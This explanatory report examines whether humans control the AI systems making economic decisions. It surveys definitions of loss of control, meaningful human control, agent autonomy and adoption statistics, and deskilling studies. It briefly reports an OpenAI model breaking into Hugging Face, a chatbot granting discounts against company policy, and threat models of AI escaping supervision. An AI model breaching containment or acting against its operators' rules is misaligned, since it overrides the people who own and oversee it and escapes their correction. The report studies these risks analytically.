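# Whether humans still control the AI systems that run economic life

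## What does it mean to say that humans have lost control of commercial AI?

Commercial AI means the AI systems that companies sell and those that businesses and public bodies use to make economic decisions. It ranges from software that sets prices in an online shop to general-purpose language models, which write text and computer code on request. Some are AI agents, which use tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. The company that builds a model is its developer, and the company or public body that uses it is its deployer. These are often different organisations.

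Some researchers claim that people have already lost control of commercial AI systems. "People" can mean individuals (a borrower, a shopper, an employee), organised groups such as companies and states, or the human species, and the claim can be true of one of these and false of the others. A bank may fully control its credit-scoring model while the applicant can neither see the score nor contest it. A wholesaler's AI purchasing agent may place orders for a whole day before anyone at the firm stops it, while the firm's customers buy elsewhere. Every company could fully control its own systems while nobody decides how fast the industry as a whole develops them. If governments fixed that pace by treaty, humanity would gain a kind of control, but most individuals would have no more say than before.

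The phrase "loss of control" covers situations that have little in common. An AI system may escape its operator's control. Operators who each control their own system may together produce a result that nobody directs. Or a few people may have firm control while most have none. A better off switch would help with an escaped system, but it would not give a borrower any control over a system that the bank can already turn off.

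### Who says that the loss has begun

On a podcast in 2026, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a "loss-of-control transition". This is the point at which AI systems can achieve whatever objectives they have, whether or not people share them, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". In a July 2026 article for Noema Magazine, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reported that Russell thinks AI has now crossed this threshold.

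Russell's quoted words are more cautious than the headline. He describes an earlier, less noticeable transition, when the time left before humans lose control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think this point has passed. Even if they are right, humans still have control until the remaining time runs out. The claim also rests on the opinions of unnamed colleagues about two lengths of time that nobody can measure. Russell does give a reason for pessimism, since people inside the companies tell him they don't know how to solve the problem and aren't really working on it.

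Gardels ties the argument to an incident earlier that month, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The break-in is good evidence that a developer failed to contain its own system, but much weaker evidence that humanity as a whole has lost control of commercial AI.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 preprint by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, makes a different version of the claim. It argues that individuals and groups can lose some control through AI far below superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across the board), and that this has long been possible. It also lists cases it considers actual losses of some control, involving modest systems: a chatbot that gave Air Canada's customers discounts against company policy, and software that wrongly flagged benefit applicants in the Netherlands for fraud.

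### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define a party as being in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that the party desires. The definition excludes travel faster than light, which nobody can attain, and winning the lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably. It also excludes foregone conclusions such as the sunrise, which people want but do not control.

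They define control using a function *f* that takes a goal *g* and a system *s*, which is whatever the party uses to reach the goal, including people and institutions. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is good enough to reach it reliably. A party is in control of a particular goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control in general if it only chooses pairs of goal and system for which *f* returns "yes". A party can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

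The yes-or-no function simplifies the idea behind it, since the same researchers insist that control comes in degrees. They also let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the party and its circumstances. If two firms used identical software that got nine invoices in ten right, a firm content with that rate would be in control of its invoicing, while a firm that needed ninety-nine in a hundred would not.

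A harder problem is that people adapt their goals to what they can get. A borrower who gives up on credit because every lender's model rejects her will achieve all the goals she has left. Chin and colleagues partly address this by arranging goals in a hierarchy, with broad ideals and strategies at the top and everyday operations at the bottom. If the borrower wanted the loan to buy a home and still wants the home, she has lost control at that higher level, even if she is content at the lower levels.

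For a party to be in control, on this account, four conditions have to hold.

The party must be able to set goals and to *reset* them, because a party that cannot change a small goal when a plan fails may lose a larger one. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can still have his holiday if he takes another route or books a later flight, but he loses all of it if he refuses to change his plan. A party can lose this ability completely, like a patient in a coma, or in one area only, like a parliament deadlocked on a single bill.

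The party needs a working *control loop*, the repeated cycle of observing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and reads again. Any of the three steps can fail. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will have little information about its elderly passengers, and may cut the routes they depend on. Good observation doesn't help if the party has a poor model of how the situation will respond. A microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the sound accurately, but the sound is amplified again on each pass until it becomes a howl.

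The loop also needs *requisite variety*, which means enough different responses, available fast enough, to deal with whatever disturbs the pursuit of the goal. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated this as a law in 1956. A heating system lacks variety in power if it is too weak for a blizzard, and variety in time if it measures the room's temperature only once a year. A party can also lack variety simply because too many disturbances arrive at once. An office that easily handles one information request may miss every legal deadline when a thousand arrive together.

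The remaining condition is *goal alignment*, which is agreement between what a part of the system pursues and what the party in charge wants. A delivery company depends on drivers who have goals of their own. Some of these, such as learning the guitar, do not affect the company's goals. But if the company pays a bonus for parcels delivered, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them. The driver, rather than the company, is then in control. Tighter rules would improve the alignment but reduce the driver's variety, since a driver who may never depart from instructions cannot cope with a closed road.

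The conditions overlap, so counting how many have failed is not very informative. The Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. One can describe this failure as a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the temperature, or as a misalignment between launching quickly and launching safely. Which description people prefer will depend on whether they want a better seal or a reformed NASA.

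Some theorists reject the vocabulary of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, are already very close to what they mean by control. That seems right as a point about terminology. But reliability is half of the definition, and the reply leaves open how reliably anyone can steer an economy by shaping its conditions.

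### Narrower meanings of losing control

Most writers on AI risk use the phrase more narrowly. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, say loss of control means that "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In this sense, people lose control of the AI system itself. The definition largely excludes pricing software because it is not general-purpose.

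*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some researchers appear to require an AI more intelligent than humans, while Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, refers to AI outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not imply that the loss is permanent. A US Senate bill's definition includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. On a plain reading of that bill, a shop's pricing agent that ignores a minimum price is a case of loss of control, but it is not one under the Singapore wording.

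Humans can lose control in either the narrow or the goal-based sense without losing it in the other. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. Those courts can no longer do their work, even though no AI system has escaped supervision. Conversely, an agent might escape supervision for an hour without undermining any of its owner's goals.

The goal-based sense is so broad that a bare statement that "humans have lost control" of AI is uninformative. If a broken thermostat counts, humans have been losing control every day for as long as they have had goals. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that loose definitions lead to "crying wolf" over events that fall short of the real danger. The breadth is less of a problem when the statement specifies who lost control, of which goal, and how badly.

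For the question of how badly, Stix and colleagues offer a scale. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, which reflects how many people an event affects and how much, and persistence, which reflects how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses to mark out national-level events.
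- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries between the categories on their scale as inexact. A pricing agent that sells a shop's stock below cost for a weekend would be a Deviation, and so would most commercial mishaps. The scale works for events, which have a beginning and a size. It does not cover gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI seizing power. The report excludes human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which means that a low score on the scale is not evidence against a slow loss of control.

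### Meaningful human control

A third approach comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one, and proposed it for self-driving cars and other civilian systems too. Its starting point is that a human "in the loop" may control nothing. For example, a person whose task is to press a button whenever a light goes on causes the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to change it.

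They propose two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A system that gets the right result still fails this condition if it would have behaved the same way had those reasons or facts been different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that grants loans for a reason that merely correlates with creditworthiness fails in the same way, however good its record.

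The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. They all mean well, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because none of them has both kinds of understanding. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the notion of meaningful human control is meant to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

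Meaningful human control differs from control over goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but leave open whose, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. A lender's software that tracks the lender's reasons, under a manager who understands it and answers for it, could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions while its borrowers control nothing. Conversely, a shop owner might hit her sales targets every month with software that nobody involved understands well enough to answer for. She would be achieving her goals, but the tracing condition would not be met.

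### Ownership, authority and supervision

Control in the goal-based sense is separate from three things that usually accompany it, the first of which is ownership. A company that rents an AI agent by the month may direct it well, while the investor who owns the agent's developer may not know what the agent is doing today. The parcel theft also shows that an owner can lack control, since the delivery company owns the truck.

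Control can mean legal authority, which is different from the ability to get what one wants. In military usage, control means authority over subordinates, and the difference rarely matters when an army obeys. But a regulator may have the right to forbid a practice and no means of detecting it, while a teenager with no authority can talk an airline's chatbot into a discount.

Moment-to-moment supervision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The person at the button supervises every moment but controls nothing. Chin and colleagues compare control to a shepherd who moves the flock with a dog and does not direct each sheep. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer them out of danger. Pilots can override these systems, but the standard policy is to defer to them in a split-second emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this case to argue that responsibility can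 lie earlier, in the pilot's pre-flight checks, or further up the chain, with the designers.

### Unused control and the cost of withdrawal

Companies often say that a human can step in at any time when they use commercial AI. As with the pilot who never overrides the system, this raises the question of whether humans are in control if they never step in.

Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* variety, which is what a system can do, from *effective* variety, which is what it will actually do when the situation arises. Only effective variety counts towards control. A heater that runs at a third of its power in mild weather has a real reserve if it would use the rest in a blizzard. If someone has configured it never to exceed a third, the extra power makes no difference. Likewise, an unused override is a form of control if its holder would notice the need for it and use it.

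Whether a party would use its control over an AI system depends heavily on what it would lose by switching the system off or going back to doing without it. Chin and colleagues touch on this when they discuss goals that a party can no longer reset. An organisation that bought a system at great expense may be unwilling to replace it when the organisation's aims change, or may be unable to switch it off at all, for instance because it runs on a blockchain.

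Whether an owner switches off a faulty AI system depends on how much it would cost to do without it. Suppose that withdrawing a pricing agent would cost a shop £20,000 in new staff, lost sales and software changes, and that the agent's errors cost £200 a week. An owner who plans a year ahead would leave the agent running, because a year of errors costs only £10,400. She would switch it off only if the errors cost more than about £385 a week. Below that level the off switch has no effect because she won't use it, and the higher the cost of withdrawal, the more misbehaviour she will tolerate. If she has a cheaper remedy, such as setting a minimum price that the agent cannot undercut, she would weigh the errors against the cost of that remedy instead.

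Depending on a system does no harm as long as the system does what its user wants, but it starts to matter when the system doesn't. Without this distinction, one could object that the argument confuses dependence with loss of control. A shop would also lose a great deal by giving up electricity, but its owner does not feel that she has lost control to the power company, since electricity rarely stops serving her purposes. How much a shop would lose by giving up a system also depends on what other shops do. A shop that gives up automated pricing alone may lose customers to faster rivals, but each shop might lose very little if they all gave it up together.

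### One pricing agent and three parties

Suppose an online shop that sells coffee machines lets an AI agent set its prices. Every ten minutes the agent checks rivals' prices and the shop's stock, chooses new prices and posts them on the website. The owner has told it to earn a certain margin and to clear the old models before the new ones arrive.

The owner can set these goals and change them in a minute. She follows a slower loop than the agent's, a weekly report on prices, sales and profit, which works if it gives the prices customers actually paid. She could never check every change by hand, but a minimum price, a maximum price and a pause button give her the variety to deal with most of what could go wrong, provided that a week is soon enough to find out. Alignment is the weak point. If the agent in practice maximises sales, because they are easier to measure than profit, it may clear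 the stock and ruin the margin. On the whole she is in control, but that would change if she had dismissed the only employee who knew how to price the stock and could no longer manage with the agent paused.

A customer who wants a decent machine for under £150 can set and revise that goal. Her feedback is poor, because she sees one price at one moment and does not know what the shop charged an hour ago or will charge tonight. She can buy, wait or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere works well if other shops price independently, but is nearly useless if their pricing agents all follow each other within minutes. The agent she faces is not aligned with her, because it works for someone whose interest in the price is opposed to hers. She may well get her machine, but her control over that goal depends on the market, and she has no control over the agent.

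The customer can have lost control only of something she controlled before, and she did not set the shop's prices even when a person chose them. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argues against all talk of losing control because people cannot lose what they never had. This objection counts against the claim that she lost control of the shop's prices, but not against the claim that she can no longer compare five shops in an afternoon, as she could when prices stayed the same until the evening.

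The competition authority wants rival shops to compete on price and not to coordinate. It can set its priorities within the law, and it has legal powers that neither the owner nor the customer has. But it may take months to open an inquiry, obtain the records and reach a decision, while the agent changes its prices 144 times a day and other shops' agents do the same. The authority doesn't need to watch every price, because owners who fear a fine have a reason to keep their agents within the rules, but that fear depends on a real chance of detection. If the authority can obtain the agents' instructions and price histories, and has staff who can interpret them, it may keep quite good control over whether shops compete, even from a distance. Without those records and staff, it has little idea when to use its powers.

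## How much of economic life do AI systems run?

AI makes a few kinds of economic decision that are individually small but enormous in number, such as which advert to show a reader. For these, it is accurate to say that AI "increasingly runs" the economy, a premise often used to argue that people have lost control of commercial AI. In most other areas, AI still advises a person or does work that a person can check, though the share of work it does unchecked seems to be growing, most visibly in software.

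"Runs" can mean three degrees of delegation. A system may *suggest*, as when it drafts a letter for an employee to edit and send. It may *act after approval*, like a coding agent that asks before it runs each command. Or it may *act alone* within limits that people set beforehand, like the coffee-machine shop's pricing agent. Approval can be a weak check, because someone who has already allowed dozens of requests may not read the next one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

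The word "algorithm" also covers two kinds of software. Some software follows fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "stay a penny below the cheapest rival but never go under £90". Other software uses machine learning to derive its own rules from data such as past sales. An owner can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do, but can often only test a learned one. Much of the automation that people now call AI follows fixed rules, and some of it is decades old.

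### Markets, adverts and prices

Securities trading was automated early, and further than any other part of economic life. In its 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates of high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were typically half or more of US share volume. Nobody could approve those orders one at a time. Many trading programs follow fixed rules. For example, a program that has to sell 100,000 shares may sell an equal number every minute to avoid pushing the price down. Others use machine learning to predict prices. The volume figure exaggerates software's role in investment, because a high-frequency firm may trade the same shares many times in a day, while a pension fund buys them once and keeps them for ten years.

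Pricing software in online shops also sets prices on its own, often by simple rules. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), followed the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling products. They identified more than 500 sellers whose prices moved so closely with a rival's price, or with Amazon's own, that software was probably setting them. This count is ten years old and covers one marketplace, so we can't infer much from it about builders or law firms, where people still set prices.

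Advertising and content ranking depend much more on machine learning. While a web page loads, an advertising platform auctions the empty space on it. In a simple version, a model estimates how likely the reader is to click on each advert, and the platform multiplies that by what the advertiser will pay for a click. If a shoe shop offers £2 and the chance of a click is estimated at 3 per cent, showing its advert is worth 6p to the platform. The shoe shop beats a bank that offers £5 but has only a 1 per cent chance of a click, because the bank's advert is worth 5p. Social media feeds rank posts in a similar way, by how likely the reader is to respond to them. People choose the budget, the audience and what the system maximises, but the system makes each choice alone.

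### Loans, insurance, jobs and complaints

Consumer lenders often use software to decide the easy cases and to advise an underwriter on the hard ones. For example, a lender may automatically approve everyone who scores above 700, reject everyone below 600 and send the rest to an underwriter. The score may come from a fixed table of points or from a machine-learning model. Upstart, a US lending platform that uses machine learning, said in 2025 that it had fully automated more than 90 per cent of the loans on its own platform. Lenders tend to involve more people in mortgages and business loans.

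Car insurers commonly quote a price online without an employee checking it, while an employee is more likely to settle a large claim. Adoption figures for the industry depend heavily on their wording. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, reported in 2022 that 88 per cent of the car insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. That figure includes insurers that had only decided to look into AI.

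Hiring software mostly makes recommendations, at least officially. Some products apply fixed rules, such as rejecting applicants for a driving job who have no licence, while newer ones use machine learning to rank candidates. If the software ranks a thousand applicants and the recruiter chooses from the top fifty without reading the rest, the software has in effect rejected the other 950 on its own. A survey would probably still record that a human makes this employer's hiring decisions.

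Customer-service chatbots used to follow scripts, but newer ones use language models. Companies often let these systems answer questions alone but have a person handle disputes and larger refunds. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the assistant's first month. That figure counts every chat equally, whether it is about opening hours or a disputed £900 charge.

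### Agents that shop and pay

Shopping agents are newer, and they show all three degrees within one activity. A chatbot that compares washing machines only suggests. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, let users buy within ChatGPT, but they first had to confirm the order, delivery address and payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, also allows purchases while the user is away. A user who is present signs off on the exact basket, while one who will be away signs an instruction in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets for under £200 as soon as they go on sale, and the agent acts alone within those terms.

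There is little evidence of how much AI agents buy. Adobe reported that visits to US retail sites from AI assistants rose by almost 700 per cent over the 2025 holiday season compared with the year before, but most of those visits were people following a link. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million "tool calls", the single actions that agents take through the company's models, such as running a command or sending a message. E-commerce, finance and customer service each made up no more than a few per cent of the calls. One group of calls, cryptocurrency trades made for profit, scored among the highest for autonomy, but Anthropic could not determine whether any of the trades were real. Shoppers have also long delegated purchases to much simpler software that few people would call an AI agent, such as a subscription that follows a fixed rule to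 send cat food every month.

### How long agents work unsupervised

People delegate software work to AI agents more than any other kind, and it accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. It is also the best-measured area, mainly because the developers can observe their own products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

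Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, a share that rose to over 40 per cent by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it fits the idea that people who don't use an override still have control if they would notice when it was needed. But interruptions show only that users noticed something, not how many mistakes they missed.

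Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions to either the person or Claude. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. A person can control the work without making most of the execution decisions, much as a client does with a builder. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and one would expect it to have the least supervision.

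According to OpenAI's figures, its own staff use Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, far more widely than its customers do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Even so, of the individual account holders who used either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, fewer than 1 per cent used Codex. The share was 17.3 per cent among business accounts and nearly 100 per cent at OpenAI.

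Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running in parallel day and night. Nobody could follow all of that work as it happened. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week studied.

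The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from a company with a financial incentive to promote the product. The same is true of Anthropic's figures, and both companies used AI models to classify much of the activity. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a developer may want its agents to look both powerful and well supervised. Anthropic found that 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. It could not see what its customers did afterwards, so the true share with some human review may be higher.

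*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers, reports similar results from interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use, in fields including banking and healthcare. The researchers found that 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and that builders deliberately limited the agents' capabilities to keep them controllable. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common these practices are. The data end in November 2025, and agents have become more capable since.

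### What the adoption surveys ask

Surveys of businesses cover far more of the economy, but most measure only whether a firm uses AI at all. The US Census Bureau polls firms every two weeks, and until October 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it replaced those words with "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose almost at once from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

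The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, while 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Firms seem to predict their own adoption reasonably well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that, on the old question, about 9 per cent planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that roughly that share did.

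A firm can answer "yes" to a survey question about AI use because one employee asked a chatbot for a slogan. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, analyses a more detailed supplementary survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among the firms using AI, 57 per cent had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to augment tasks.

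*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, run in May and June, on the extent to which their organisations were using AI agents in each business function. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Of the respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. These are percentages of respondents rather than of firms. The definition covers what an agent can do, not whether a person approves it, so organisations that are scaling agents may not be letting them act alone. For any single function, the share of respondents scaling agents was between 3 and 12 per cent.

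Other surveys give much higher numbers. In late 2025 and early 2026, economists surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article on the results, 78 per cent of the American firms used some AI technology. The Census figure for the same winter was 18 per cent. According to the St. Louis Fed, weighting accounts for much of why executive surveys give higher figures.

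### The case that the premise is exaggerated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption as separate processes. Adoption can go only as fast as organisations can retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. By one estimate, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

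Later surveys contain plenty of evidence that AI use is shallow. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89 per cent of the firms saw no effect on productivity over three years. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI stayed at 37 per cent, even as more organisations scaled the technology. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that just 6 per cent of small-business workers who use AI automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

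Some sceptics went further and argued that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited a drop in the old Census series and a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 per cent in June 2025 to 37 per cent in September. That argument looks weaker now that McKinsey has found large companies expanding their use of agents, although the rate measured by the new Census question has changed little.

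The slow-diffusion argument is stronger, but it relies on historical cases such as electricity, where factories took decades to reorganise. Johnston and colleagues use the same example and suggest that agents may spread faster, because trying a new way of working with software costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. Neither side can settle this from a year or two of data. The flat earnings figure doesn't settle it either, because AI can make many decisions without improving anyone's profits.

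### The case that surveys undercount

Surveys may also miss a lot of AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms about eight specific technologies for any business purpose, and European firms report five times as much use on that basis as for production alone. The St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the United States and predicted that 34 per cent of American firms would be using AI in early 2025, twice what the Census measured even after it broadened its question. The Fed suspects that respondents recognise more of their own AI use when they see a list. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share at 46.6 per cent from spending data, but Ramp sells expense software and its customers aren't a random sample of businesses.

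Even accurate answers to these questions would leave out AI that a firm doesn't know it is using. A baker who has never opened a chatbot may truthfully tell the Census Bureau that she doesn't use AI. But a model at her card processor screens each payment for fraud, a delivery app's model ranks her shop in its listings, and an advertising platform's model selects who sees her adverts. Spending data would miss these models too, because her invoices are for payments, deliveries and advertising and don't mention AI.

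The two cases conflict less than they appear to. The evidence of shallow use mostly concerns AI that firms knowingly adopt, where people usually remain involved. The undercount is probably largest for AI inside purchased services, which often acts alone. The baker can't change the settings of any of the three models, so her position may matter more to the question of control than that of a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot.

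### What share of economic decisions can anyone estimate?

Some of this activity is measurable, including automated trading's share of stock market volume, the share of loans that one lender approves without a person, and the tool calls on one developer's system. Firms' knowing use of AI can also be roughly estimated. If 18 per cent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 66 per cent of those used it solely to augment tasks, then about 6 per cent of all firms used it for anything more. Most of these were probably still a long way from letting AI run the business.

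No one can give a figure for the whole economy, and better surveys would only partly help, because decisions have no natural unit. The coffee-machine shop's agent sets prices 144 times a day, or 52,560 times a year. If its owner makes a thousand business decisions a year, including whether to renew the lease, the agent makes 98 per cent of the shop's decisions by number. Weighting decisions by money would lower the agent's share, but would require working out how much of each sale was due to the price and how much to the owner's choice of stock. She also chose the agent's goals and limits, so anyone counting has to credit the resulting prices either to her or to the software.

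## Do individuals control the AI that acts for them or decides about them?

People have a good deal of control over the AI tools they choose for themselves, and much less over AI that others use to evaluate them. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft a job application can reject the draft, ask for another or write her own. If the employer's software then ranks her 600th out of a thousand applicants, she will probably never see the ranking and can't have it redone.

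A user easily meets the first of the four conditions of control, because she sets the task and can change it. She may not meet the variety condition if she can no longer manage without the tool, or the alignment condition if the tool pleases her without serving her aims. A person the AI makes decisions about also has goals, but she often lacks the information and options she needs to pursue them.

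### After the assistant is gone

Someone who can do a task only with an AI assistant controls that task only while the assistant is available. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online to test how quickly such dependence can appear.

In the first trial, all participants worked through fifteen fraction problems. For the first twelve, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the result by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning. This group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

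The 17-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the group working alone but kept weak participants who had copied their answers from the AI. In the second trial, they tested everyone without help beforehand and used that score instead. The gap shrank to 6 points (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76 per cent against 89).

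The groups also differed in how much they had practised. Before the final fraction problems, one group had just attempted eleven or twelve by themselves, while many in the other had copied answers. Some of the gap may reflect the AI users' missed practice rather than lost skill. The trials had no third group that spent the time on something unrelated, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They also tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

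How people used the assistant seems to affect how well they did later. In the second trial, the 61 per cent who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the people who never had an assistant. The groups had scored about equally beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the poorer results. If it did, users have some control over how dependent they become.

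### Doctors with and without AI

Experienced professionals may also lose skills when they work with AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 Polish endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics had introduced AI that helps to detect growths during the examination, and used it on some dates but not others (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

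The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, and the patients differed somewhat between the periods. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a longer trend might explain the fall. Its search found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

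A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The trial could have missed a small effect, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

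The two findings may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI.

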